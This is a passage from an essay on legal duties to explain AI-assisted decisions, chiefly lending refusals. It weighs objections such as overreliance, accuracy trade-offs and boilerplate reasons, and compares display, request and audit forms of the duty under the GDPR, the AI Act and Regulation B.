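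A legal duty to explain could also make people less likely to avoid explanations. Chan found that people with a financial interest in following the AI were more likely to skip its reasons. A law could require the reasons to appear on the screen automatically, but it could not make officers read them. Officers who do read them may also become more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

This last point is the most serious argument against showing reasons to decision-makers. Defenders of a duty to explain can answer that explanations vary in quality, and that the law could require ones that people can check, such as a path through the maze or the source document. No rule discussed here requires this, though the FDA's guidance comes closest because it emphasizes identifiable sources and missing data.

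Another objection is that a duty to explain would force companies to give up accurate but complex models. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls this trade-off a myth and argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on well-prepared tabular data. Blattner and colleagues' simple model was clearly worse, but it was a linear regression on only a few variables, and a more carefully built simple model might have come closer. None of the laws above bans complex models, and lenders can calculate attributions for them afterwards. A duty to explain would reduce accuracy mainly if regulators required the model itself to be simple.

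Mohammadi and colleagues also report the view of Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, that people are bad at explaining their own decisions too, and that watching an AI's outputs over time is a better test of it than its explanations. This seems right for judging a system as a whole, but it doesn't help an applicant whose file contains an error, because a system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one person.

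Finally, a duty to explain can become a formality. A bank that must give a reason for every refusal may settle on a few safe phrases. The CFPB issued its 2023 circular because lenders were tempted to use the sample reasons whether or not they fitted. More specific rules help only if they are enforced, and an applicant who receives a false but plausible reason is unlikely to complain.

### Display, request or audit

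A law can require organisations to show reasons in every case, to supply them when someone asks, or to open the system to auditors.

| Form of duty | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display by default | A US refusal notice with the reasons included | Reaches people who would not ask | Encourages stock phrases, and may increase overreliance among decision-makers |
| Supply on request | GDPR Article 15, AI Act Article 86 | Effort goes to people who want to use the reasons | Misses people who do not know that they have grounds to ask |
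| Auditor access | The EU AI Office's powers under the amended AI Act | Can reveal patterns across many cases and test whether reasons are faithful | Does not by itself tell an applicant why they were refused |

Showing reasons by default makes most sense for refused applicants. They already have the decision, so the reasons can't lead them to accept bad advice from the AI, though false reasons can still lead them to fix the wrong problem. Regulation B also allows the lender to tell applicants only that they may ask for the reasons within 60 days. This saves the lender work, but applicants who assume the refusal was justified will not ask, even though their records may contain mistakes.

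Showing decision-makers explanations by default risks overreliance. A request button avoids imposing explanations on people who don't want them. However, Chan's bidding experiment suggests that people with private information, who could gain most from an explanation, may not press it.

A customer may ask for an explanation months after the refusal, when the bank has already updated its model. If the bank produces the explanation only then, it may describe the new model instead of the one it used in the decision. A law that requires explanations on request therefore also needs to require the bank to keep the original model, the inputs and the output.

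Auditors, unlike officers or applicants, can change one fact in thousands of files to see which decisions change, and can compare stated reasons with the results. Mohammadi and colleagues recount a case from the 1990s that shows why it helps to examine what a model has learned. Researchers had trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed, and it rated those with asthma as low-risk. In the training data, these patients had often gone straight to intensive care, so most of them survived. Anyone who followed the network's ratings would have sent some very sick people home, and only an examination of the network exposed the error.

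Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. These powers mainly cover systems built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they use, and systems within very large online platforms. National authorities would normally still oversee a bank's credit model. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, but few may exist until the postponed rules apply.

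These forms of duty can support one another. A lender has more incentive to give faithful reasons if it knows an auditor may test them, and applicants' complaints can show the auditor where to look. The EU Court's treatment of trade secrets already combines these duties by letting an authority examine an algorithm that the applicant may not see.

Neither the experiments nor the two models measure how a legal mandate affects the quality of decisions. The experimenters chose the explanations, whereas a company under a legal duty may write as little as the law allows. Lenders also cannot easily compare refusals with and without Regulation B, since the rule applies to all of them. The delay in Europe offers a better opportunity, because before December 2027 a bank could introduce explanations in a random half of its branches, for officers in some and for refused applicants in others. It could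 then compare the branches on repayment, successful complaints and the number of refusals later reversed.
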